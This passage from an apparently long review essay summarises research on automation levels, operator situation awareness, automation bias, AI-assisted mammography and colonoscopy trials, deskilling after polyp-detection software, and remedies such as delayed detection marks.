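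Both gains came from experiments by Endsley and Kaber. The larger one appeared in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of the game with the coloured boxes. Awareness rose with the level of automation (τ = +0.60), and so did the workload that the students reported (τ = +0.80). Their performance after the computer handed the task back hardly depended on the level. Perhaps eliminating boxes by hand took so much attention that students with more help had more time to look around. In the navigation task, students may have learned about the situation mainly by making the decisions, so the help removed their reason to learn. Both explanations are guesses, but they suggest that the same degree of automation can improve awareness in one task and reduce it in another.

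The team also pointed out that, in eight of the nine experiments that measured both, τ was higher while the machine worked than after it stopped. This pattern doesn't by itself show that automation harms people, because a better machine should improve results while it is running and can't help once it is off. Harm shows only where performance after the breakdown falls as automation rises, and the second row of the table gives that relationship.

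Ranks also discard a lot of information. An experiment that compares just two designs can score only −1, 0 or +1, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a very large one, and a real difference that a small experiment couldn't confirm counts as zero. The team acknowledged that this coarse scoring may have made them underestimate the trends.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

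The meta-analysis's most influential conclusion is that people become much more vulnerable to a failure when the machine starts to relieve them of choosing what to do. Six of the 18 experiments compared a machine that gathers or analyses information with one that also chooses an action. In these six, the average τ was +0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 for performance by hand after it stopped, far worse than the −0.34 for all the experiments together. Onnasch and her colleagues advised that people keep at least some part in decisions and actions where the ability to take over is a serious concern.

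This is encouraging for delegating perception, because cueing, labelling and sensor fusion all lie on the safer side of the boundary. But according to the meta-analysis's table, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 rests on those two. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin and used the simulated process plant described earlier. The conclusion is plausible, but the estimate is much less reliable than it looks.

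A direct comparison supports it from another angle. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had people play a battlefield commander in a 2007 experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. A map showed enemy units, friendly units, artillery and a headquarters, each in its own colour. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They had one of four kinds of help:

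- a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts, and no recommendation;
- a list of all the pairings in order of priority;
- the three best pairings;
- the single best pairing.

The team treated the plain list as information automation and the other three as decision automation with increasing authority. The automation was correct 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

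When the help was right, people made more accurate choices with it, and they gained more when it had more authority. Decision automation also made them significantly faster. When the help was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision automation, but not with the plain list. The loss was larger when the help was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had less reason to doubt it. In an earlier air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) similarly found that an imperfect aid hurt performance more when it recommended an identification for a target than when it only reported the target's status.

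The experiment doesn't show that decision automation is worse overall. If a right recommendation raises accuracy by G and a wrong one lowers it by L, people gain on average whenever L is less than r/(1 − r) times G, where r is the share of recommendations that are right. At 80% reliability, a wrong recommendation can lower accuracy by up to four times as much as a right one raises it before average accuracy falls below the unaided level. At 60%, the limit is one and a half times. Someone choosing where to fire may still reject the automation, because a wrong attack can do harm that no number of good ones makes up for.

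Parasuraman and his co-authors attribute the difference to what each kind of help leaves the person to do. A plain list doesn't rank the options or hide the facts, so the person still has to weigh them and may find the mistake. People who receive a recommendation may also stop looking for options the machine hasn't offered. On this evidence, the researchers advise designers to automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high level if necessary, but to keep decision automation at a moderate level unless it is almost perfectly reliable.

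The map in this experiment had already identified every unit by colour and left out no enemies, so "information automation" here meant arranging correct facts that were in plain view. A sonar program that overlooks a mine also belongs to the early stages, but its output lacks the fact the analyst needs. The targeting task provides very little evidence about that case.

Some evidence also favours leaving the last step to the person for reasons other than the risk of wrong advice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants did a simulated flying task under manual control, partial automation and full automation. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and participants decided when to release the weapon. They responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.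 Keeping the decision to fire seems to have left them more alert, although it also gave them a little more to do.

### Nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson, an engineer in Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies control rooms at a Norwegian research institute, think that level-of-automation modelling rests on the wrong kind of evidence. In about twenty years of realistic simulator experiments with people who operate complex plants, they had found that the models rarely predicted what happened. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, was subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".

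In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection is that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and that in some of those four the task lay partly or wholly outside the participants' expertise. In one of the four, military personnel directing drones did worse on the automated task as automation increased, and their awareness didn't change. In another military group, neither task performance nor awareness was related to the level of automation. Air traffic controllers showed no relation on any measure. Airline pilots did better with more automation, but that experiment contributed no data on awareness or on taking over.

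None of the four studies found that professionals lost awareness as automation increased. Only the air traffic control experiment measured manual performance after a breakdown, so together they provide almost no evidence on whether professionals take over badly. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis doesn't establish the effect in complex work, but these results don't refute the effect either.

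Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. They ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief valves, both by hand and with a computerised system at three degrees of automation. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. Operators handled this failure no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved. The improvement was large: the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation left after the study's other factors were taken into account. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer the designers of complex systems.

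Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), which makes five objections. The most serious is that the model predicts trouble when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the simulator the valve failed and the support system kept working. A system that helps operators manage faults would naturally help them more, or at least do no harm, if it did more of the work.

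This seems right, so the experiment answers a different question from the one in dispute. The answer is still useful, because equipment probably fails more often than the software that monitors it, and a plant manager would like to know that more automation does no harm when equipment fails. But the experiment can't show what happens when the software itself is wrong.

The measure of awareness is also open to question. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various readings were in the plant's current state. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators could judge importance well from general knowledge of the plant, but taking over depends on knowing the actual values. The freezing technique tests that knowledge directly.

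Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance data showed no loss, but Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight. Neither position is obviously correct. People misjudge their own awareness, but licensed operators who say they are losing touch with a system have presumably noticed a real problem.

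The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and handling the failure. It also had only eight crews in each of its counterbalanced conditions, perhaps too few to reveal a moderate loss in handling the failure. The small sample can't explain the gain in awareness, however, because an experiment too small to find an effect doesn't usually find a large one in the opposite direction. Whether that gain is real depends on how well the questions measured awareness.

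David Kaber, who worked with Endsley on the ten levels, takes a position between the two sides. His paper appeared before the nuclear experiment, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied to it in 2018. They report that Kaber accepts that individual experiments have produced inconsistent results, but wants to refine the levels into a more detailed scheme and test it. He also thinks that designers find the levels handy and shouldn't discard them until there is a replacement. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber lists further weaknesses himself, including the complaint that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

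Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that adding detail will make levels of automation useful, and they cite examples from practice. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked the levels of cockpit automation from low to high. After some experience they dropped the ranking, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other systems on and off separately, so the combinations don't form a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

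The meta-analysis has a similar problem. Its rules can rank two systems by how automated they are when one acts at a later stage or has more authority, but not when one acts early with great authority and the other acts late with little. For example, they can't rank a program that silently deletes sonar detections against one that suggests a search route the analyst may ignore, although navies have to choose between such designs.

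### A stopped machine and a missed target

Analysing information may be the safer thing to automate, even though marks on images made people miss a large share of the targets that the machine had left unmarked. The two findings can both be true because they concern different failures.

In the meta-analysis, performance after a failure means how well people do a task by hand after the machine that had been supporting them breaks down completely. They don't have to discover the failure. When a machine misses a target, however, it keeps running as usual, and the only sign of failure is in a part of the image that it has given the operator no reason to examine. The meta-analysis counted this kind of error as a sign of poor situation awareness, not as a failure to take over, so misses are not included in the figure of −0.90.

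The ideal analyst from the earlier example shows how far apart the two can be. This analyst found 84% of the targets alone but, with a higher criterion for unmarked images, only 46% of those that a running detector had missed. Now suppose that the detector visibly crashes. The analyst goes back to the old criterion and finds 84% again. An experiment that switched the machine off would find no harm from automation, while one that let it miss targets would find that the analyst's hit rate had almost halved. The analyst is equally skilled throughout. (Whether real analysts keep their skill after months with a machine is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

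In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, air traffic controllers did worse when their aid missed a conflict than when they had no aid. The same experiment has a τ of zero on every measure in the meta-analysis, so a loss on a single missed warning can evidently be missing from a summary of this kind.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (2007), Rovira and Parasuraman gave controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than by hand. With an imperfect one, their performance dropped significantly, and misses tended to do more damage than false alarms, though this trend was marginal. Detecting a conflict comes before deciding what to do about it, so the aid automated a stage that is supposedly safe to automate.

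The boundary may also lie in a different place for people whose job is to find things. A commander given a picture of the battlefield still has to choose a unit and a target, and may notice a mistake in the picture while doing so. A radiologist or sonar analyst has much less left to work out. Once a machine has labelled an echo "mine", the next step usually follows from the label, so the analysis in effect determines the decision. This would explain why wrong BI-RADS categories misled radiologists so badly, even though a category is only an interpretation of an image and doesn't recommend a treatment. Having some thinking left to do that could expose the machine's error seems to protect people, and the stage at which the machine acts is only a rough guide to whether any such thinking remains.

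Researchers have started to measure these failures separately. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to an aid that worked, then compared a first failure in which it gave wrong advice with one in which it gave none. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compares automation that recommends actions with automation that carries them out, using a simulated submarine task in which participants track the position and heading of surrounding vessels, classify them and mark how close each will come. It measures whether people detect a failure separately from how well they do the work by hand afterwards. Both versions of the automation choose actions, so the comparison also tests whether letting the machine carry out its choices makes a further difference.

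This distinction affects which assurance to ask for when buying a detection system. Evidence that crews cope well when the system goes down applies to cases like the 747, but not to cases like Detroit, where the equipment was silent and the crew took the silence to mean they could go. A filter that deletes faint echoes is a harder case than either. It acts at the earliest stage, where the advice from the targeting experiments would allow the most automation, but it leaves the analyst nothing to check.

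## Detection with the machine's help and after it is removed

Someone choosing a detection system will mainly want to know whether operators find more targets with it. They can, even if they become passive in all the ways described so far. In the letter experiment, good cues made people miss some targets but helped them find many more. Hospital trials have measured the net effect on detection in real patients, and a few studies have also measured how well doctors do when they work alone again.

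### What a person and a machine could find together

Signal detection theory sets an upper limit. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2.0 and a machine with a d′ of 1.5 examine the same image, and chance affects the evidence each of them gets in separate ways. The best way to combine the two is to multiply each observer's evidence by that observer's d′ and add the results. Images with a target then score higher than images without one by 2.0² + 1.5² = 6.25 on average, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of √6.25 = 2.5. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 gives the team's d′, which is 2.5. In general,

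d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(machine)²).

If half the images contain a target and there is no bias towards either answer, the person alone is right 84% of the time, the machine alone 77% and the ideal team 89%. The less accurate machine still helps the team because it is sometimes right when the person is wrong.

That gain shrinks quickly if the person and the machine find the same images hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between the random parts of their evidence, the best possible team in this example reaches a d′ of only about 2.1. Real detectors probably share some of people's difficulties. The colonoscopy software, for example, was slow to box the polyps that people were also slow to find. The formula also assumes that the person looks as carefully as when working alone and that the machine reports how strong its evidence is, while most detectors either draw a box or don't.

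### Why people do worse than a good aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to this limit. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange, when the split was only 52 to 48. An aid with a d′ of 3.0 gave its answer before each image appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

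Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's answers without looking at the images. An ideal team would have been right about 96% of the time, making roughly half as many errors as the aid alone.

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with those that seven possible strategies would have produced. The table gives each strategy's d′ relative to the d′ people achieved across the three experiments.

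| Strategy | Predicted d′, compared with the actual one |
|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, with more weight on the better observer (the ideal) | 1.00 higher |
| Average both sets of evidence with equal weight | 0.92 higher |
| Shift the criterion by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | 0.69 higher |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid thinks so | 0.46 higher |
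| Always follow whichever of the two is better alone | 0.29 higher |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 higher |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | 0.27 lower |

People's scores were closest to those of someone who sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements, but their pattern of answers didn't match that strategy. Bartlett and McCarley favour the explanation that people shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have (to −0.54 and +0.60, when the ideal was −1.19 and +1.19). People in other detection tasks also adjust too little when the odds change. Another explanation, that each person sides with the aid at a fixed personal rate, fitted the data equally well, but only if those rates were spread evenly from never to always, which seems unlikely.

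In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, which people could have used to decide when to defer to it. The number made no difference, as the aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments and by 0.55 in the one without it. Bartlett and McCarley later tried other ways of displaying the aid's judgment in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and found that the format did not change how much people depended on the aid.

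These people relied too little on a good aid, whereas the people in the missile experiment deferred too readily to a robot whose advice was uninformative. Neither group matched its reliance to the machine's accuracy. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved performance, while one that was right 60% of the time didn't. People came closest to the ideal with the worst aids. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, explains that this is because the ideal way to use a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. By the formula above, an aid that is right 60% of the time could raise a d′ of 2.0 only to 2.06.

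*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports the same inefficiency in a task closer to real work. The results were similar for the rested sonar analysts, who found no more targets with the machine's circles than without them, and for the students who searched sonar images for Knocton and colleagues. If the students' errors had been independent of the aid's, an ideal team would have been right about 92% of the time, about ten points more than the students managed.

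### Breast screening

A good enough machine can still raise detection a great deal. The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. About 90% of the mammograms in the software group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so the trial compared two radiologists with, in most cases, one radiologist using software.

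Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
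|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. These results are strong evidence that the arrangement works. If radiologists had relied on the software and missed many of the cancers it left unmarked, those cancers would have appeared as interval cancers, which showed no sign of increasing. The Swedish radiologists may still have missed more of the unmarked cancers, as the Nottingham readers did, but the software found so many others that the totals would not show it.

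Headlines have overstated the evidence on interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers with the software against 93 without it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers aimed to show that the rate with the software was no more than 20% higher. They narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

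Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the software group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without the software. Some of them would presumably have become dangerous later, and finding these early is the point of screening. Others might never have caused harm and so would not have needed treatment. How many there were of each is unknown because, as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

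Other screening programmes also report gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which software raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women when one reader examined each mammogram. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the software alone found about as many cancers as the usual two radiologists (ratio 0.98). The review advises against using its pooled figure for these trials and MASAI because they addressed different questions. In everyday German screening, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with software and 5.7 without. In Denmark, it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 while false alarms fell.

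### Colonoscopy in trials and in everyday practice

The standard measure of a colonoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, report a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. Software that draws boxes around polyps raised this rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%. Most of the gain came from very small growths. Doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

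*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger meta-analysis of 44 trials, in which the detection rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with software. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer, hardly changed (0.16 per examination with software and 0.15 without).

This makes the health benefit hard to estimate. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a finding that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate goes with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. At that rate, an eight-point gain would mean about a fifth fewer cancers. But the 3% figure comes from comparing doctors, and doctors with high rates probably find more of the dangerous adenomas as well as the tiny ones. Software that mainly helps find more tiny ones may not prevent as many cancers.

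Doctors in these trials usually knew whether the software was on, which may have changed how they searched. Sinonquel and colleagues avoided this problem by having doctors work without the software while a second observer watched the same examination with it. The observer's extra findings raised the detection rate by only 1.1 percentage points and changed the recommended date of the next examination for 2.3% of patients.

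Studies of everyday practice are also less favourable than the trials. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies and an international trial in ordinary clinics, neither of which found a gain among experienced doctors. Some of those doctors may have ignored the boxes, as the people in the dot task partly ignored their aid. In mammography, the benefit doesn't drop in the same way between trials and practice, possibly because the software also takes over a second reader's work, so the benefit doesn't depend only on a busy doctor responding to a box.

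### Skills that nobody practises

The trials don't show how well people do once the machine is gone. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people less prepared to take over from it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the machine and step in when it can't handle a situation. Because the machine does the routine work, operators no longer practise the skills they need to step in, and the situations that require them are likely to be difficult. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

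Her argument was about people who control industrial processes, and it fits detection imperfectly. A doctor who uses polyp software still does most of the work, steering the camera and watching the whole video. But the doctor gets less practice at finding polyps unprompted, because the software usually finds them first, as it did in the video experiment described earlier.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after the software arrived

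Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that started using polyp software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre so that doctors could get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

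The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Some accounts give the second rate as 22.1%, a figure from an earlier report of the study. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In the same months, the rate on days with the software was 25.3%.

In the later examinations, the detection rate was about three points higher with the software than without it, but still below the doctors' own rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit because they compared it with doctors whom it had already made worse. This could apply only to trials in which the same doctors used the software regularly.

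The study had no comparison centres without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. One possible cause is a change in the patients. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't account for.

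The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that this increase, rather than the software, could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). A rushed doctor might well withdraw the camera faster, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times.

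If software normally raises detection by about a fifth, the 25.3% rate with it suggests that the same doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of those patients without it, close to the 22.4% they achieved on unaided days. Easier patients, rushed doctors and doctors who had become worse would all produce this pattern, so the 25.3% figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

The drop also varied by centre. It was about 12 and 8 points at the two centres with the highest initial rates, but only about 1 and 4 points at the others. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best centres' rates fell most, but the weakest centres' rates should then have risen, and they didn't. The detection rate of the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts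 for about two thirds of the missing detections. The fall among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, was not statistically significant.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have mainly missed smaller growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare in this sample to rule out a decline in detecting those too.

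### Norwegian doctors after the software was gone

The trial by Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without polyp-detection software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven doctors were inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial) and six were experienced. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

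| | Before | With software | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

(An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval.)

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. The inexperienced doctors reached 36.3% in the last phase mainly because those with high rates did most of the examinations, rather than because of a lasting gain. The group would have reached 35.8% if each doctor had kept their rate from the first phase.

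These results weaken the case for a large, lasting loss. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the range for the experienced Norwegian doctors, but the Polish interval is wide, from 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest loss would be compatible with both studies.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss because its measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, where the software helps most and the Polish doctors may have lost most. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning. Their examinations in the last phase came on average about 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden some damage. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

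Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the rest of the Norwegian team point out that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during months when they were also using the software on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any harm may fade after doctors stop using the software.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is mostly reassuring but limited. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced, though doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and report that those who had trained with software did better in later examinations.

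There is much less evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez, who searched the medical literature up to August 2026, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence that doctors lose unaided skill. MASAI did not test whether its radiologists could still read as well without the software. But in a US survey that Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

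### Losing a skill and losing a habit

"Deskilling" can mean a decline in what a doctor can find when searching as carefully as possible, or in how carefully the doctor usually searches. These call for different evidence, because a doctor who has lost the habit of checking the edges of the screen may miss polyps for weeks yet still find them in a test.

The Polish result, if the software did cause it, looks more like a lost habit than a lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma after 27 years of practice, particularly for doctors who were still doing unaided examinations on many days, but it is long enough to get used to searching less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible, which describes a change in effort more than in ability. They also cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which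 people found fewer cancers in mammograms when they expected help from a computer, an expectation that could make them search less carefully but couldn't erase their skill.

The Norwegian result fits this reading, because a habit should recover once the software is removed. But the trial's results include only each doctor's average over the whole last phase, so a doctor who started that phase badly and recovered after 20 examinations would be hard to tell from one who was never affected.

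Researchers could test more directly whether doctors have lost a habit or a skill. They could sort the examinations done after the software's removal by date and check whether detection falls at first and then recovers. They could also show doctors the same recorded examinations before and after months of using the software, and ask them to search as thoroughly as they can. Doctors who had lost only a habit should do as well as before. Eye tracking would also help, since losing a habit should mostly make doctors miss more polyps that they never looked at.

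Bainbridge's argument should apply most strongly to operators whose machine does the searching for them. A colonoscopist using detection software still sees the whole bowel at every examination, but a sonar analyst who opens only the patches of seabed that a program has marked gets almost no practice at finding mines on unmarked seabed. The analyst still gets plenty of practice at judging whether a marked object is a mine. After a year of that work, the analyst might be as good as ever at rejecting rocks and much worse at searching when the program fails. None of the colonoscopy studies tests this kind of work.

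## Ways to keep the operator looking

A sonar analyst who opens only the patches of seabed that a program has marked might search the rest too if the marks appeared later, or if someone hid test targets on the unmarked seabed. The program could also return some of the work to the analyst. These remedies act on different causes of passivity, and nearly all of them take up time that the machine is meant to save. Professionals have tried only some of them. Air traffic controllers and Army pilots have tested machines that return work to the operator, but most experiments on when and how to show marks used students.

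### Searching before the marks appear

Designers can hide the machine's marks until the operator has answered. Until then, the marks can't draw the operator's eye away from the rest of the image, and the operator can't copy the machine's answer.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this order with 20 students, who searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions. Kunar had pasted a cancer into 100 of the images. Simulated software drew a box around 60 of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. It also drew a box on a quarter of the healthy images. In one session the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, the students answered first, then saw the image again with its box, if it had one, and answered a second time.

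The students missed 21% of the cancers when the boxes appeared late and 29% when they appeared immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, students missed more cancers if it appeared late (11% against 6%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds. When there was no box, the order made no significant difference. This is discouraging because operators most need to search for themselves when a cancer has no box.

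Some of the gain may not come from better searching. The students answered only "present" or "absent" without pointing to the cancer, so someone who accepted a misplaced box still scored a hit. Their second look lasted about half a second, too short for a new search, after a first look of 1.25 seconds. Kunar thinks they took the box as a sign that they had missed something. If so, they did better by trusting the machine rather than looking harder. But the same trust should have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it didn't.

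Another objection is that people search less carefully the first time if they know that help is coming. Du-Crow and colleagues, whom Kunar cites, tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks. Kunar thinks her own results count against this objection. But she compared late marks only with early ones, so her students' first look may also have been less thorough than an unaided search.

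US regulators already require radiologists to search a mammogram unaided before they switch on the computer's marks. But a large study by Lehman and colleagues, which Patterson and Kunar describe, found that the marks did not improve screening. The software was older, but the result suggests that searching first doesn't guarantee a benefit.

Designers could also let operators decide whether to see the marks. In Kunar's other experiment, students could ask for the boxes after their first answer. They did so on only 34% of the images, so marks shown on request can't replace a second reader. The students missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared at once (32% against 26%) but raised far fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

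Judging first has a similar weakness outside visual search. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three short criminal cases online, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But after the people who had judged first saw the advice and could revise their verdict, only 43% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave the same pattern.

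In the first experiment, when the AI's wrong verdict was on the screen, only 25 of the 150 participants adopted it, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium probability of guilt". The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, so asking for a first judgment is more useful if someone records it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that a third party should settle disagreements.

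The main drawback of searching first is the extra time. Marks speed up the review of an image largely by shortening the search, which they can't do if they appear afterward. An operator who looks properly both before and after the marks appear will take longer than one who works alone.

### Wording, scores and reasons

Wording a machine's message less confidently can make people rely on it less without improving their detection. In experiments with students, Patterson and Kunar compared the messages "Cancer Present" and "Cancer Likely". The difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was smaller with "Cancer Likely", so the students depended less on the hedged message. But they were also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue (a lower d′).

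Patterson and Kunar also cite an experiment in which people searched more thoroughly after the researchers described the aid as less accurate. This is easy to do, but an operator who believes that an accurate detector is inaccurate will also dismiss more of its correct marks. Telling operators to ignore the marks doesn't fully work either, because the marks still attract attention.

A score could help people more than a box because it shows how strong the machine's evidence is. Signal detection theory suggests that the gain is small when targets are common. In the earlier example of a person with a d′ of 2.0 and a machine with a d′ of 1.5, the ideal team was right 89% of the time using the machine's score. With only a yes-or-no answer, the person could still reach 88% by adjusting the criterion perfectly. That may be why the number that Bartlett and McCarley displayed beside their aid's answer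 made no difference, though their participants were also far from using the plain answer well. A score should help more with the 8,920 unmarked images, because it can show the analyst which to open first, while a detector that only draws boxes treats them all alike. The title of a 2017 paper by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe says only that such graded information "can be more effective than binary marks".

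Machines can also give reasons for their advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested changes of route. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and seeing the reasoning made little difference. Reasons seem to help most when people have no other way to judge the advice, so they may help a radiologist less, because the radiologist can check the image on the screen.

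### Planted targets

Operators search less when they expect to find nothing, so one remedy is to add artificial targets for them to find. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, a technique called threat image projection. After the screener reports or misses the object, the software reveals that it was artificial.

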